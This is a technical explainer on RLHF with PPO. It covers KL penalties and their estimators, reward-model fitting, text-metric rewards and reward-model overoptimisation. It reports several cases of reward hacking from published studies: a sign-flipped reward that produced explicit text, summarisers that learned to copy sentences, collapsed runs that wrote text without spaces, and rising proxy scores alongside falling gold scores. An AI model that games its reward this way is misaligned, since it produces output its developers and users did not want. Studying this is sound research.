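Ziegler and colleagues gave three more practical reasons for the penalty. It keeps the outputs varied, and it keeps them close to the kind of text on which the reward model is valid. It was also part of the task in their style experiments, where they asked labellers to judge only whether a continuation was positive or descriptive and relied on the penalty to keep it coherent and on topic.

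Without the penalty, a generator trained for positive sentiment produced strings of cheerful words such as "easily easily easily". Replacing the penalty with an entropy bonus also gave gibberish. The deduction −β log(π/ρ) equals −β log π + β log ρ. On average, the first term is an entropy bonus. The second rewards text that is probable under the reference model, and without it nothing favours ordinary English.

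Fluent text can still be terrible, as a bug in one run showed. The bug reversed the sign of the score, but training still pulled the generator towards natural language. Labellers had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the generator learned to write it in response to any opening, however innocent. A later section covers whether the penalty can stop a generator from exploiting a flawed score.

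### Adjusting β to reach a target distance

Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL distances, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments they therefore chose a target distance and let a controller adjust β after each batch:

e = (measured KL − target KL) / target KL, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2

new β = β × (1 + 0.1 × e)

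Suppose the target KL is 10 nats and the generator is at 15. The relative error is 0.5, which the limit cuts to 0.2, so β rises by 2%. If the KL is below the target, β falls. Since β can change by at most 2% per batch, doubling it takes at least 35 batches. This avoids sudden changes but is still fast compared with a full run, which had about 1,950 batches in the style experiments.

The KL target was 6 nats for descriptive text and 10 nats for positive text. For summaries, the penalty coefficient β was fixed instead, at 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts.

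An adaptive controller makes runs easier to compare, but someone still has to choose its target. Developers have since mostly abandoned such controllers, and Hugging Face removed its own when it rewrote TRL. In *Lecture 10* of a course on post-training, Lambert says that current practice is a small fixed β or, in many recipes with checkable answers, no penalty at all. The recipes for two recent Chinese models, GLM-5 and Kimi K3, do not penalize drift from a reference model. Lambert says that in long tasks with many tool calls, the gap between the generator under training and the copy that writes the texts is the more pressing problem. Developers now control that gap with algorithm changes that serve a similar purpose to clipping.

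### Estimating the distance from samples

Like the average score, the KL distance is a sum over all possible texts, so the training program has to estimate it from the texts the generator writes. The simplest estimate for one text is log( π(y)/ρ(y) ), and its average over the generator's texts is the KL distance by definition. This logarithm is the sum of log(π/ρ) over the tokens, so PPO subtracts β times the log ratio from the reward at each token.

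Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, named this estimator K1 and compared it with two alternatives. With u = ρ/π, the probability under the reference model divided by the probability under the generator, the three are

- K1 = −log u
- K2 = ½ (log u)²
- K3 = u − 1 − log u

K1 is right on average but noisy. It is negative whenever the generator gives the sampled token less probability than the reference model does, although a KL distance can't be negative. K3 adds u − 1 to K1. This term averages zero over the generator's samples, so K3 is also right on average. K3 is never negative, because log u is at most u − 1. K2 is never negative either, but it is slightly wrong on average.

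Schulman tested the estimators on pairs of normal distributions. When the true KL divergence was 0.005 nats, the standard deviation of K1 was 20 times the true value, compared with 1.42 times for K3. At 0.5 nats the difference was much smaller, with K1 at 2 times the true value and K3 at 1.7 times. K2's bias grew from 0.2% of the true value at 0.005 nats to 25% at 0.5 nats.

In the earlier two-output example, where training moves the generator from 50% A to 90% A, K1 and K3 give very different values for individual samples.

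| Output | Generator | Reference model | K1 | K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.588 | 0.143 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.5 | −1.609 | 2.391 |
| Average over the generator's samples | | | 0.368 | 0.368 |

K1 and K3 have the same average, but their values for B have opposite signs. K3 can also become very large for tokens that the generator has nearly stopped producing. If B's probability fell to 0.001, K1 for B would be −6.2 and K3 would be 493.

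Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models*, propose an estimator that reduces the noise in the KL estimate without changing its average. At each position, it averages over every possible next token instead of using only the sampled token.

### In the reward or in the loss

A KL estimate can go in the reward or in the loss. PPO usually puts it in the reward, where it is a fixed number, like the score, that multiplies the gradient of the log-probability. *DeepSeekMath* introduced GRPO with the K3 estimate in the loss, where backpropagation differentiates the estimate itself. The same estimate gives different gradients in the two places.

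The KL distance is an average over texts that the generator writes. A change in the weights changes which texts those are, and it also changes the estimate for each text. The product rule therefore gives the gradient of the average estimate K as a sum:

∇E[K] = E[ K ∇log π ] + E[ ∇K ]

The KL estimate K contributes only E[K ∇log π] to the gradient when it is put in the reward, and only E[∇K] when it is put in the loss. Tang and Munos (2025) worked out the consequences for each estimator in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*.

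**K1 in the reward** gives the correct gradient because E[∇K1] is zero. The reference model doesn't depend on the weights, so ∇K1 equals ∇log π, which averages to zero for the same reason a baseline leaves the policy gradient unchanged. In the example, the penalty lowers A's reward by 0.588β and raises B's by 1.609β, which moves the generator back towards an even split.

**K1 in the loss** only adds noise, because its gradient is zero on average. In a small test where Tang and Munos used it to try to bring a generator closer to a target distribution, the distance grew.

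**K3 in the loss** follows the gradient of KL(ρ, π), the distance with the two models swapped. Its minimum is still at the reference model, so it pulls the generator toward that model. But combined with a score, it leads to a different best generator, with probabilities βρ(y)/(c − r(y)), where the constant c makes them add up to one. If A, B and C from the three-output example are single tokens, C gets a probability of 65% at β = 1, compared with 1.7% under the intended penalty. The same β can therefore have very different effects in PPO and GRPO.

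**K3 in the reward** can push the generator away from the reference model. In the two-output example, it deducts 2.391β from B but only 0.143β from A. The generator already produces B too rarely, and the larger deduction makes B even rarer.

Putting the estimate in the loss causes a further problem when texts have many tokens. An early token affects what the generator writes later, and so how far the later tokens drift, but a loss computed separately for each token ignores this effect. When the estimate is in the reward instead, the penalties on later tokens count towards the advantage of earlier ones, just as the score does.

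K2 is useful in the loss, even though it is the only one of the three that is wrong on average. Its derivative is log(π/ρ) ∇log π, the correct gradient, which K1 in the reward also gives for a single token. K3, which *DeepSeekMath* uses, estimates the distance correctly on average but has the wrong gradient. According to *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), verl has an option that reports K3's value but uses K2's gradient. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) compared the three estimators in the loss, using a policy-gradient method that treats each whole text as one action. K2 was stable, K3 produced sudden spikes in the gradient, and with K1 the generator drifted without restraint. Those experiments used diffusion language models, which don't write one token after another, so they are only indirect evidence about ordinary generators.

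The problem arises because the samples come from the generator itself. If they come from a frozen model instead, and the penalty is the KL divergence from that model to the generator, changing the generator's weights doesn't affect which texts are sampled. *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* (2026) explains that K1 and K3 then both give correct gradients when used in the loss.

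### Four arrangements tested on language models

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested K1 and K3 in both places. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 competition mathematics problems from the MATH dataset, using a program to compare each final answer with the correct one. They chose RLOO as the optimiser, which has no value model, so that differences between runs would come from the penalty. They sampled five answers per problem and tried β at 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1.

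| Estimator and placement | Gradient correct on average? | Training with RLOO |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | Yes | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | No | Unstable at several values of β |
| K3 in the reward | No | Partial or complete collapse at every β |
| K3 in the loss | No | Stable |

The results mostly fit the mathematics. When putting K1 in the loss didn't destabilise training, the model performed about as well as one trained with no penalty, as it should if the penalty's average effect is zero. Llama was more sensitive to the added noise than Qwen, and was stable only at β = 0.1.

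Shah and colleagues then compared the two stable arrangements on two mathematics tests and three sets of college-level questions in physics, chemistry and biology, subjects the models hadn't trained on. K1 in the reward did better on all five. At β = 0.05, its average relative advantage for Qwen was 6.21% in mathematics and 19.06% in the sciences. For Llama it was 15.94% in mathematics and 3.65% in the sciences. These are relative gains, so 19% would mean a rise from 40% to about 48%. Because the advantage was larger in the sciences for Qwen but in mathematics for Llama, the results don't support a general claim that the correct gradient mainly improves performance on unfamiliar subjects.

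K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss penalise different distances, so the same β doesn't necessarily restrain the policy equally in both, which weakens the comparison. K1 in the reward also did better at larger values of β, so its advantage is less likely to come from an unlucky choice of β. Comparing runs at equal KL distances, as Ziegler and colleagues did with their controller, would be a more direct test.

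A further experiment gives better evidence that the gradient matters. Putting the same estimate in both the reward and the loss supplies both parts of the gradient, so even K3's gradient is correct on average. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen this way for 150 steps at β = 0.1, again with RLOO. Every arrangement with a correct gradient beat K3 in the loss alone. K1 in the reward alone was best in mathematics, and K3 in both places was best in the sciences. The researchers also measured how varied the outputs were and how far the models had drifted, but neither explained the difference in performance.

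PPO normally makes several updates per batch, and after the first update none of the four arrangements gives an exactly correct gradient. Shah and colleagues tested a mild case of this by splitting batches of 1,024 into groups of 256. Training with K1 in the reward stayed stable, while training with K1 in the loss or K3 in the reward became even less stable.

They also trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 on texts from much older copies of the generator, up to 20 updates behind. The task was Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. They used Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, and set β to only 0.005. Training was unstable without a penalty, but either K1 in the reward or K3 in the loss stabilised it.

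With fresh samples, however, a stronger KL penalty (higher β) lowered scores on the mathematics task in both stable arrangements. On a separate task with RLOO, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 had to predict a program's outputs from its inputs or its inputs from its outputs, and it scored best when trained with no KL penalty.

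## How well does PPO work with learned reward models and text metrics?

The KL penalty limits how far PPO moves a generator, but the direction depends on the score. Models trained with PPO on scores from a reward model have written summaries that people prefer to human-written ones. When other researchers repeated that work with different models, some runs produced text with no spaces between words.

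### Fitting a reward model to comparisons

To build a reward model, developers usually take a trained language model and replace its last layer, which gives a probability for every token, with one that outputs a single number. They then show people two answers to the same prompt and record which one each person picks. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, assumes that the probability of picking answer a over answer b depends only on the difference between their scores:

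P(a beats b) = σ( r(a) − r(b) ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

If the scores are equal, each answer wins half the time. An answer that scores 1 point more wins 73% of the time, and one that scores 2 points more wins 88%. Training minimises the Bradley–Terry loss:

−log σ( r(winner) − r(loser) )

Suppose the reward model scores one answer 2 and another 0. The loss is 0.13 if the person picked the first and 2.13 if they picked the second. Pairs that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin contribute almost no gradient, so training concentrates on pairs that it scores similarly or ranks wrongly. Ziegler and colleagues extended this loss to comparisons among four options.

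In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain that comparisons reveal only differences between scores. Adding 100 to every score would not change the predictions, so the zero point is arbitrary. Developers therefore centre the scores before PPO uses them. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) shifted the scores so that human-written summaries averaged 0. Huang and colleagues did the same by adjusting a constant in the reward model's last layer. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their scores to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on the starting model's texts.

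Centring gives meaning to fixed scores, such as the −1 for an unfinished summary. It doesn't change which generator is best under the KL penalty, because a constant added to every text's score cancels out. It also can't make scores comparable across prompts, because labellers only compare answers to the same prompt. The summaries of one post may all score higher than those of another without being better. PPO's value model takes the prompt as input and can learn these offsets, while GRPO removes them by subtracting each prompt's average score.

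The scale of the scores affects the result. Suppose labellers prefer a to b 73% of the time, which corresponds to a score difference of 1 point. At β = 1, the best generator under the penalty multiplies the reference model's odds of a over b by the labellers' odds, about 2.7. At β = 0.05, which both Stiennon and Huang used, it would turn this mild preference into a near certainty.

### The first experiments, in 2019

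Ziegler and colleagues first used a classifier trained on Amazon reviews as a simulated labeller, which always picked the most positive continuation. PPO with a reward model trained on 20,000 to 60,000 of these picks raised the classifier's score nearly as much as training directly on that score.

Hired labellers then picked the most positive or most vividly descriptive continuations of passages from books. Just 5,000 of these comparisons per style were enough for labellers to prefer the PPO-trained GPT-2 to the original on 88% of passages for positive text and 86% for descriptive text. Labellers also preferred it 77% of the time to a generator trained on the review classifier's score, so a ready-made classifier was a poor substitute for labels on the actual task. Using 20,000 comparisons instead of 5,000 made no clear difference.

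Summaries took many more labels and gave stranger results. With 60,000 comparisons for each dataset, the PPO summaries won these shares of head-to-head comparisons:

| Opponent | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 | 96% | 91% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 97% | 80% |
| Human-written summaries | 96% | 84% |
| First three sentences of the text | 45% | 40% |

A 2019 summarization model beat human-written summaries 96% of the time but lost to the first three sentences of the text, which is suspicious. The model had learned to copy whole sentences, which it did 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles. It varied which sentences it copied and almost never began with a greeting such as "hi". But the original GPT-2 also skipped greetings, so this is weak evidence that the reward model had learned much beyond a preference for copying.

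Copying made the summaries accurate. When the researchers checked 30 summaries from each dataset, 26 of the Reddit summaries and 29 of the news summaries made only claims that the source supported, compared with 8 and 19 for supervised fine-tuning. The instructions told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but didn't mention copying, and a labeller in a hurry can check a copied sentence quickly. PPO and the reward model both worked as intended, but the labels didn't measure what the researchers wanted.

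Starting PPO from the supervised model reduced whole-sentence copying to 6% on Reddit posts and 30% on news, but only 11 of 30 Reddit summaries and 20 of 30 news summaries were accurate. Labellers preferred the copying model 80% of the time on Reddit posts and 74% on news.

The researchers also tested whether it helps to collect labels during training. A reward model that has seen only the original generator's texts may judge badly once PPO has changed the generator. In the online version of the experiment, labellers therefore kept comparing new texts from the current generator, and the researchers retrained the reward model 19 times. This made no difference for style. For summaries, labellers preferred the online version about 65% of the time on both datasets. (The paper's introduction gives 71% for Reddit.)

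The size of this gain is uncertain because results varied a lot between runs. On Reddit posts, for example, the generator trained with 60,000 labels beat the one trained with 30,000 only 40% of the time. Online collection also made careless labellers harder to catch, since their answers could reach the reward model before anyone checked them. Ziegler and colleagues recommended collecting labels in large batches between training runs instead.

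### Better labels and larger models

Stiennon and colleagues followed that advice. They trained their labellers, answered questions in a shared chat room, and collected about 65,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries. They also used larger models and started PPO from a supervised summariser. Labellers preferred summaries from a PPO-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. A PPO-trained model with 6.7 billion parameters won about 65% of the time after adjusting for the length of its summaries, which had raised its win rate by about 5 percentage points.

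This larger model didn't copy more than its supervised counterpart. About 46% of its word pairs matched the original post, compared with 49% for the supervised model. Training with PPO on human comparisons therefore doesn't have to produce a model that mostly copies. But the labels, the models and the starting point had all changed since 2019, so we can't tell which change mattered most.

The reward models still had faults that PPO could exploit. When a person improved a summary by making it shorter, the larger reward model scored the shorter version higher less than two-thirds of the time, while other people preferred it about 76% of the time. The smaller reward model usually gave a summary a higher score if it ended with "What should I do?", even for posts from a forum where people tell embarrassing stories and don't ask for advice.

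### The 2024 reproduction

Huang and colleagues repeated the Reddit experiment with Pythia, a family of openly available language models. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, using four random seeds for each size, and had GPT-3.5 compare the models' summaries with human-written ones. Larger models did better, and GPT-3.5 rated the best 6.9-billion-parameter model's summaries better than the human-written ones nearly 80% of the time.

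GPT-3.5 also chose longer summaries more often, and PPO made the summaries longer. But PPO still beat supervised training among summaries of similar length. The 80% is not directly comparable with Stiennon and colleagues' results, because they used human judges.

Two of the four runs with the smallest model failed badly, reaching KL distances of about 50 and 85 nats. GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries to human-written ones less than 20% of the time. The generators had stopped putting spaces between words, and one summary began "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedmeinsocialmedia". These runs still had higher reward after the KL penalty, which is the quantity PPO maximizes.

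With β = 0.05, the penalty for a distance of 85 nats is only 4.25 points of reward. The smallest reward models' scores spanned nearly 14 points on ordinary validation data, so a generator could gain much more than 4.25 points by finding texts whose scores were too high. Stiennon and colleagues' model of similar size, trained with the same β, had ended at a distance of 18 nats.

The smallest reward models also agreed with the judge, GPT-3.5, on only about 40% of pairs, which is worse than chance. The two larger sizes agreed with it on 73% and 77%. The low agreement doesn't explain why only two of the four runs collapsed. Each seed had its own reward model, so the models in those two runs may have had worse flaws, or PPO may have found the flaws in only some runs.

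Some researchers use the KL distance to screen out such runs. De Langis, Koo and Kang (2024), in *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation*, used PPO to train a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA2 model on scores from style classifiers. They discarded every run whose final KL distance was above 20 nats, because in their experience large distances coincided with repetitive text. Discarding these runs is a sensible way to get a usable generator, but it means the published results don't show how often training fails.

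Their experiments also show that results depend heavily on how a classifier's output is converted into a score. For text that should be both negative and informal, a generator rewarded with the sum of the two classifiers' probabilities achieved both styles 38.5% of the time. Giving 1 point for each style that a classifier detected and −1 for each that it didn't raised this to 56.8%. One likely reason is that a probability close to 0 hardly changes when the text improves slightly, so PPO gets little signal from the improvement.

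### What text metrics reward

Text metrics need no labellers, only a reference text. BLEU combines the shares of matching single words, pairs, triples and four-word sequences, p₁ to p₄:

BLEU = B × (p₁ p₂ p₃ p₄)^¼

B is 1 if the output is longer than the reference and exp(1 − reference length/output length) otherwise. The formula multiplies all four shares, so an output with no matching triple scores zero unless the program smooths the result.

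Suppose the reference summary is "The landlord has still not repaired the broken fridge in my flat". Two possible outputs score as follows:

| Output | True? | BLEU | ROUGE-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The landlord has now repaired the broken fridge in my flat | No | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| My fridge is broken and the landlord will not fix it | Yes | 0 | 0.09 |

The first output reverses the reference's meaning but keeps most of its wording, while the second keeps the meaning in mostly different words. A reader wants to know whether the fridge works, but both metrics reward matching the reference's words. BLEU also rewards matching its length. Neither metric compares the output with the original post, and Stiennon and colleagues note that ROUGE hardly changes when a summary's sentences are shuffled.

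These errors partly cancel out when researchers average over many texts. In *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*, Böhm, Gao and colleagues (2019) acknowledge that ROUGE scores match human judgements well when used to compare whole summarisation systems. But across 2,500 individual summaries, they found that the scores hardly helped identify the ones people liked. This is a serious problem for PPO, which learns from the scores of individual texts.

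### Training on ROUGE and BLEU

Stiennon and colleagues found that ROUGE also became less useful as the summaries improved. It agreed with labellers about 57% of the time on pairs of summaries from their supervised models, but only about 50% of the time on pairs from the PPO-trained model, which is no better than chance.

They also tested ROUGE as the target, using best-of-n sampling rather than PPO, with up to 2,048 summaries per post from the supervised model. Quality, as judged by people, peaked sooner and much lower than when they selected summaries with a reward model. With reward models, best-of-n and PPO gave similar quality at the same average score, so PPO would probably have done badly with ROUGE too.

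Ramamurthy and colleagues (2022) used PPO with text metrics in *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing*. They released the training library RL4LMs and GRUE, a benchmark of seven tasks, including translation, summarisation and writing a sentence with a given set of words. GRUE grades each task on several metrics and measures naturalness separately, to make it harder for a model to succeed by exploiting one metric.

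"Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing?" found that reinforcement learning generally matched human preferences better than supervised training, and that combining the two worked best. On a task that rewarded positive film reviews, the generator easily reached high scores without the KL penalty, but its text became less natural. The paper also introduced NLPO, a variant of PPO that lets the generator choose only among the tokens that a recent copy of it considers most probable. NLPO was more stable than PPO and did better in both automatic and human evaluations.

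Using several metrics is a good precaution, but it doesn't protect against a fault they share. BLEU, ROUGE and METEOR, another metric in the benchmark, all reward overlap with a reference, so a false summary that keeps the reference's wording can score well on all three.

BLEU did better in more recent work. *BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared BLEU with people's choices between pairs of chatbot answers. With five reference answers per prompt, written by other language models, BLEU matched people's choices 74.2% of the time. An 8-billion-parameter reward model reached 76.7%, and always choosing the longer answer reached 65.1%.

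They then trained three models with GRPO, not PPO, on 5,000 prompts for which the starting model's answers had low BLEU scores. The table gives the average result on four tests of instruction following:

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| GRPO with random scores | 35.3 | 25.8 | not tested |
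| GRPO with a reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| GRPO with BLEU | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |

BLEU came close to the reward model on the larger Qwen model, did clearly worse on the smaller one, and did slightly better on Llama, where supervised training beat both. The control runs with random scores show that GRPO training alone doesn't account for the gains. BLEU was up to 48 times faster to compute than the reward model's score.

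BLEU worked here when ROUGE had failed on summaries, probably more because the texts were very different than because of the choice of metric. Chang and colleagues found that a version of ROUGE matched people's judgments about as well as BLEU did. Two chatbot answers may differ in an obvious way, such as a wrong population figure or a missing translation, which comparison with a good reference will reveal. Short summaries from one competent generator differ in subtler ways that word overlap can't detect.

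The quality of the references also matters. When a model with 0.5 billion parameters wrote them, BLEU's agreement with people fell to 60.9%, lower than the rate from always choosing the longer answer. BLEU also did badly on mathematics, probably because the same result can be written in many ways. The models went through the 5,000 prompts only once, so these experiments don't show whether quality would eventually fall, as it did with ROUGE.

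Repeating this with PPO would require choosing β again. In one of Chang and colleagues' examples, a good answer has a BLEU score of 0.18 and a bad one 0.10. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's scores, so the small gap doesn't matter much. With PPO and β = 0.05, the best generator would favour the good answer over the bad one only about 5 times as strongly as the reference model does.

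### PPO with reward models in 2026

Liu, Shi and Sun describe PPO as one of the most widely adopted methods for training on human feedback. Developers still use it with reward models mainly for qualities that no program can check, such as helpfulness or style. They can also skip the reward model and train directly on comparisons between responses, using Direct Preference Optimization.

Judging by *UMM-RM* (Fu and Xue, 2026), the PPO recipe has changed little since 2020. Fu and Xue start from a supervised model, fit the reward model with the Bradley–Terry loss, and run PPO with a clip range of 0.2 and λ = 0.95. The main difference in settings is a weaker KL penalty, with β at 0.01 instead of 0.05.

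Much recent work has focused on making reward models harder to exploit. Some researchers train several and combine their scores, which makes scoring slower. Fu and Xue instead make eight copies of part of a single reward model, train the copies to specialise, and then average their weights to produce a network of the original size.

They tested this on models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, using a 13-billion-parameter reward model to provide the gold score. For a 1.1-billion-parameter model, PPO with an ordinary reward model kept raising the proxy score, while the gold score rose early and then collapsed. With the averaged reward model, the gold score peaked higher and ended much higher than with the ordinary one, but still fell after its peak. The 13-billion-parameter reward model was trained on the same comparisons as the smaller ones, so it may share some of their errors and fail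 to detect some of the loss in quality.

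## How far can a learned score be optimised before quality falls?

Researchers use the term overoptimisation when the gold score falls while the proxy score keeps rising, as in Fu and Xue's experiments. It is a case of Goodhart's law, an adage from economics: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." A developer would like to know where the gold score will peak before training passes that point, but measuring the whole curve with human labellers is expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a large reward model in place of the labellers in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022).

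### A reward model as the labeller

The gold score came from OpenAI's 6-billion-parameter reward model for InstructGPT. A generator with 1.2 billion parameters wrote pairs of answers to the same prompts, and the gold model labelled 100,000 pairs, marking the answer it scored higher as the better one. Gao and colleagues kept a tenth of these comparisons for testing and used the other 90,000 to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised the generator against each proxy, with either PPO or best-of-n sampling, and scored its answers with the gold model. All but one of their PPO experiments ran without a KL penalty.

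They shifted the gold scores so that the starting generator averaged 0, and rescaled them to a standard deviation of 1. A gold score of 0.5 is therefore half a standard deviation above the starting generator's average.

The gold model's scores are also flawed. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", it gave "A sponge" 0.48 and a laboured sentence about potholes 0.55. A small proxy had picked the first as the best of 10 answers and the second as the best of 30,000. The experiment measures how far a proxy departs from the gold model, but not the further gap between the gold model and what people want. The copied summaries of 2019 came from faults in the labels, which this experiment leaves out.

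### Two curves and their peaks

Gao and colleagues plotted gold scores against d, the square root of the KL distance from the starting generator. For small changes to a model, KL distance grows with the square of the change, so its square root behaves more like an ordinary distance. Two formulas fitted the results:

PPO: gold score = d(α − β log d)

best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

Here α and β are constants fitted to the data, with different values for the two methods. Roughly, α describes how much the gold score rises at first, and β describes how quickly that gain shrinks as optimisation continues. This β is not the weight of the KL penalty, which was zero.

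The peak is where the derivative is zero. For PPO the derivative is α − β log d − β, so the peak is at

d = exp(α/β − 1)

and the gold score there is βd. For best-of-n the derivative is α − 2βd, which puts the peak at

d = α/(2β)

with a gold score of α²/(4β).

OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* reports that reinforcement learning typically reached about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall. Setting α = 0.43 and β = 0.2 reproduces that peak, at d = exp(2.15 − 1) = 3.16, or 10 nats, where the gold score is 0.2 × 3.16 = 0.63. For best-of-n, if α = 0.6 and β = 0.15, the peak is at d = 2, or 4 nats, with a gold score of 0.6.

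| KL distance (nats) | d | Gold score, PPO | Gold score, best-of-n | Samples needed for best-of-n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 6 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 150 |
| 10 | 3.16 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 60,000 |
| 25 | 5 | 0.54 | −0.75 | 200 billion |

The last column uses the standard formula for the KL distance of best-of-n, log n − (n − 1)/n.

The PPO curve is fairly flat around its peak, so stopping a little late lowers quality only slightly. The curve returns to zero at d = exp(α/β), which is e times the value of d at the peak. The KL distance there is therefore about 7.4 times the KL distance at the peak, or 74 nats in the example. The best-of-n curve returns to zero at four times the KL distance of its own peak.

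The best-of-n formula has better evidence behind it than the PPO formula. Gao and colleagues chose it when they had data only up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and then tested its predictions up to n = 60,000. The PPO formula can't be right near the start, where its slope is infinite, but they kept it because the alternatives they tried fitted or extrapolated worse. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, fitted the PPO formula to Direct Preference Optimization and two similar methods, using GPT-4's judgements as the gold score. It fitted well, but so did a quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n formula. The evidence that quality peaks is therefore stronger than the evidence that the curve includes a logarithm.

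Other researchers have also found this peak. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated the design with openly available models and flipped a quarter of the labels to approximate how often human labellers disagree. Both PPO and best-of-n overoptimised. They then trained five proxies that differed only in their random seeds and used the lowest of the five scores. This stopped the gold score from falling with best-of-n, even at 12,500 samples, but only reduced the fall with PPO and no KL penalty.

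### Larger reward models, more data, larger generators

Larger proxies helped in a regular way. For PPO, Gao and colleagues could use the same α for every proxy size, while β fell smoothly as the proxies grew. A small fall in β moves the peak a long way, because β sits inside an exponential. If β in the example drops from 0.2 to 0.15, the peak moves from 10 nats to 42 and its height rises from 0.63 to 0.97. (For best-of-n, both constants changed with size.)

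More comparisons helped too, though less regularly. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Collecting more data helped more than repeating the same data. Guessing gives a loss of log 2, or 0.693. One pass over 2,000 comparisons brought the loss to 0.686, four passes brought it to 0.684, and one pass over 8,000 comparisons brought it to 0.655. The extra passes didn't improve the gold score.

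The generator's size had little effect on how far the proxy could be optimised, although a more capable generator might be expected to find the proxy's flaws sooner. Gao and colleagues trained generators with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same 12-million-parameter proxy. The larger one started with a higher gold score and gained less from training, but both reached their peak gold score at almost the same KL distance, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. Results were similar with a 3-billion-parameter proxy. However, the researchers compared only two generator sizes, and they warn that their curves may not hold for models capable enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately.

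Rafailov and colleagues did find that model size had a strong effect. Their models with 1 billion parameters overoptimised almost immediately, while their models with 6.9 billion were less prone to it. But in the methods they studied, the generator is also the reward model, so a larger generator means a larger reward model. Their result may therefore reflect the same benefit that Gao and colleagues got from larger proxy reward models.

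### Retraining the reward model along the way

Ziegler and colleagues retrained their reward model as the generator changed, and the PPO formula predicts how much this can help. Suppose there are k rounds of training, each with a new proxy and each covering a distance d/k. Suppose also that the distances add up and that α and β stay the same in every round. The total gold score is then

k × (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

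Retraining therefore adds βd log k. In the example, splitting the 10 nats among four rounds adds 0.2 × 3.16 × log 4 = 0.88, which more than doubles the original 0.63. Gao and colleagues expected the formula to fail once the rounds became very short, and didn't test it.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four such rounds with PPO. The generator had 410 million parameters and the gold model had 7 billion. In each round, the gold model labelled new answers to 1,000 instructions. Overoptimisation shrank from round to round but never disappeared, and most variants gained little after the third round. Training each new proxy on all the comparisons so far worked much better than using only the latest ones. Restarting the generator from the supervised model each round was also safer, because a generator that had overoptimised early often failed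 to recover.

The gains shrink roughly as a logarithm predicts, since going from one round to two adds more than twice as much as going from three to four. But this isn't a real test of the formula, because the total distance wasn't fixed in advance and the proxies improved between rounds, whereas the formula assumes that they stay equally good.

### Why KL distance can't compare optimisers

In the table above, the best stopping point for PPO is 10 nats, which is well past the best stopping point for best-of-n. The table's constants are illustrative, but Gao and colleagues also found in their experiments that PPO needed more KL distance than best-of-n both to improve the gold score and to damage it.

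Best-of-n changes the generator's distribution only by favouring answers with higher scores. PPO changes the generator's weights, which also affects wording, punctuation and other features of its answers. These changes add to the KL distance even if they affect neither score. Without a penalty, PPO's KL distance grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, while that of best-of-n grows only with the logarithm of n. As OpenAI notes, the same KL distance can therefore reflect different amounts of optimisation in the two methods.

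Mroueh (2024) explains in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* that the usual formula for best-of-n also gives only an upper limit, in general, on the distance from the reference model. Suppose a reference model writes A or B with equal probability and A scores higher. The best of 60,000 samples is almost always A, so the actual distance is log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula gives 10 nats. The formula should be close for long answers with finely graded scores, where ties are rare, but it can be far off with a checker that returns only 0 or 1.

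Plotting the gold score against the proxy score makes PPO and best-of-n look much more alike. PPO starts with a larger gap between the two scores but peaks at a higher gold score. KL distance is still useful for comparing runs with the same optimiser, where Gao and colleagues found consistent peaks. But a KL limit found with best-of-n is little help in deciding when to stop PPO.

### Selecting for noise

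An imperfect score doesn't have to cause a fall in quality. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus random noise, and the noise has nothing to do with the answer's quality. Choosing the answer with the highest proxy score then selects partly for quality and partly for lucky noise. This is regressional Goodhart. If quality and noise are both normally distributed, the expected gold score of an answer with proxy score s is

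average gold + (s − average proxy) × Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise))

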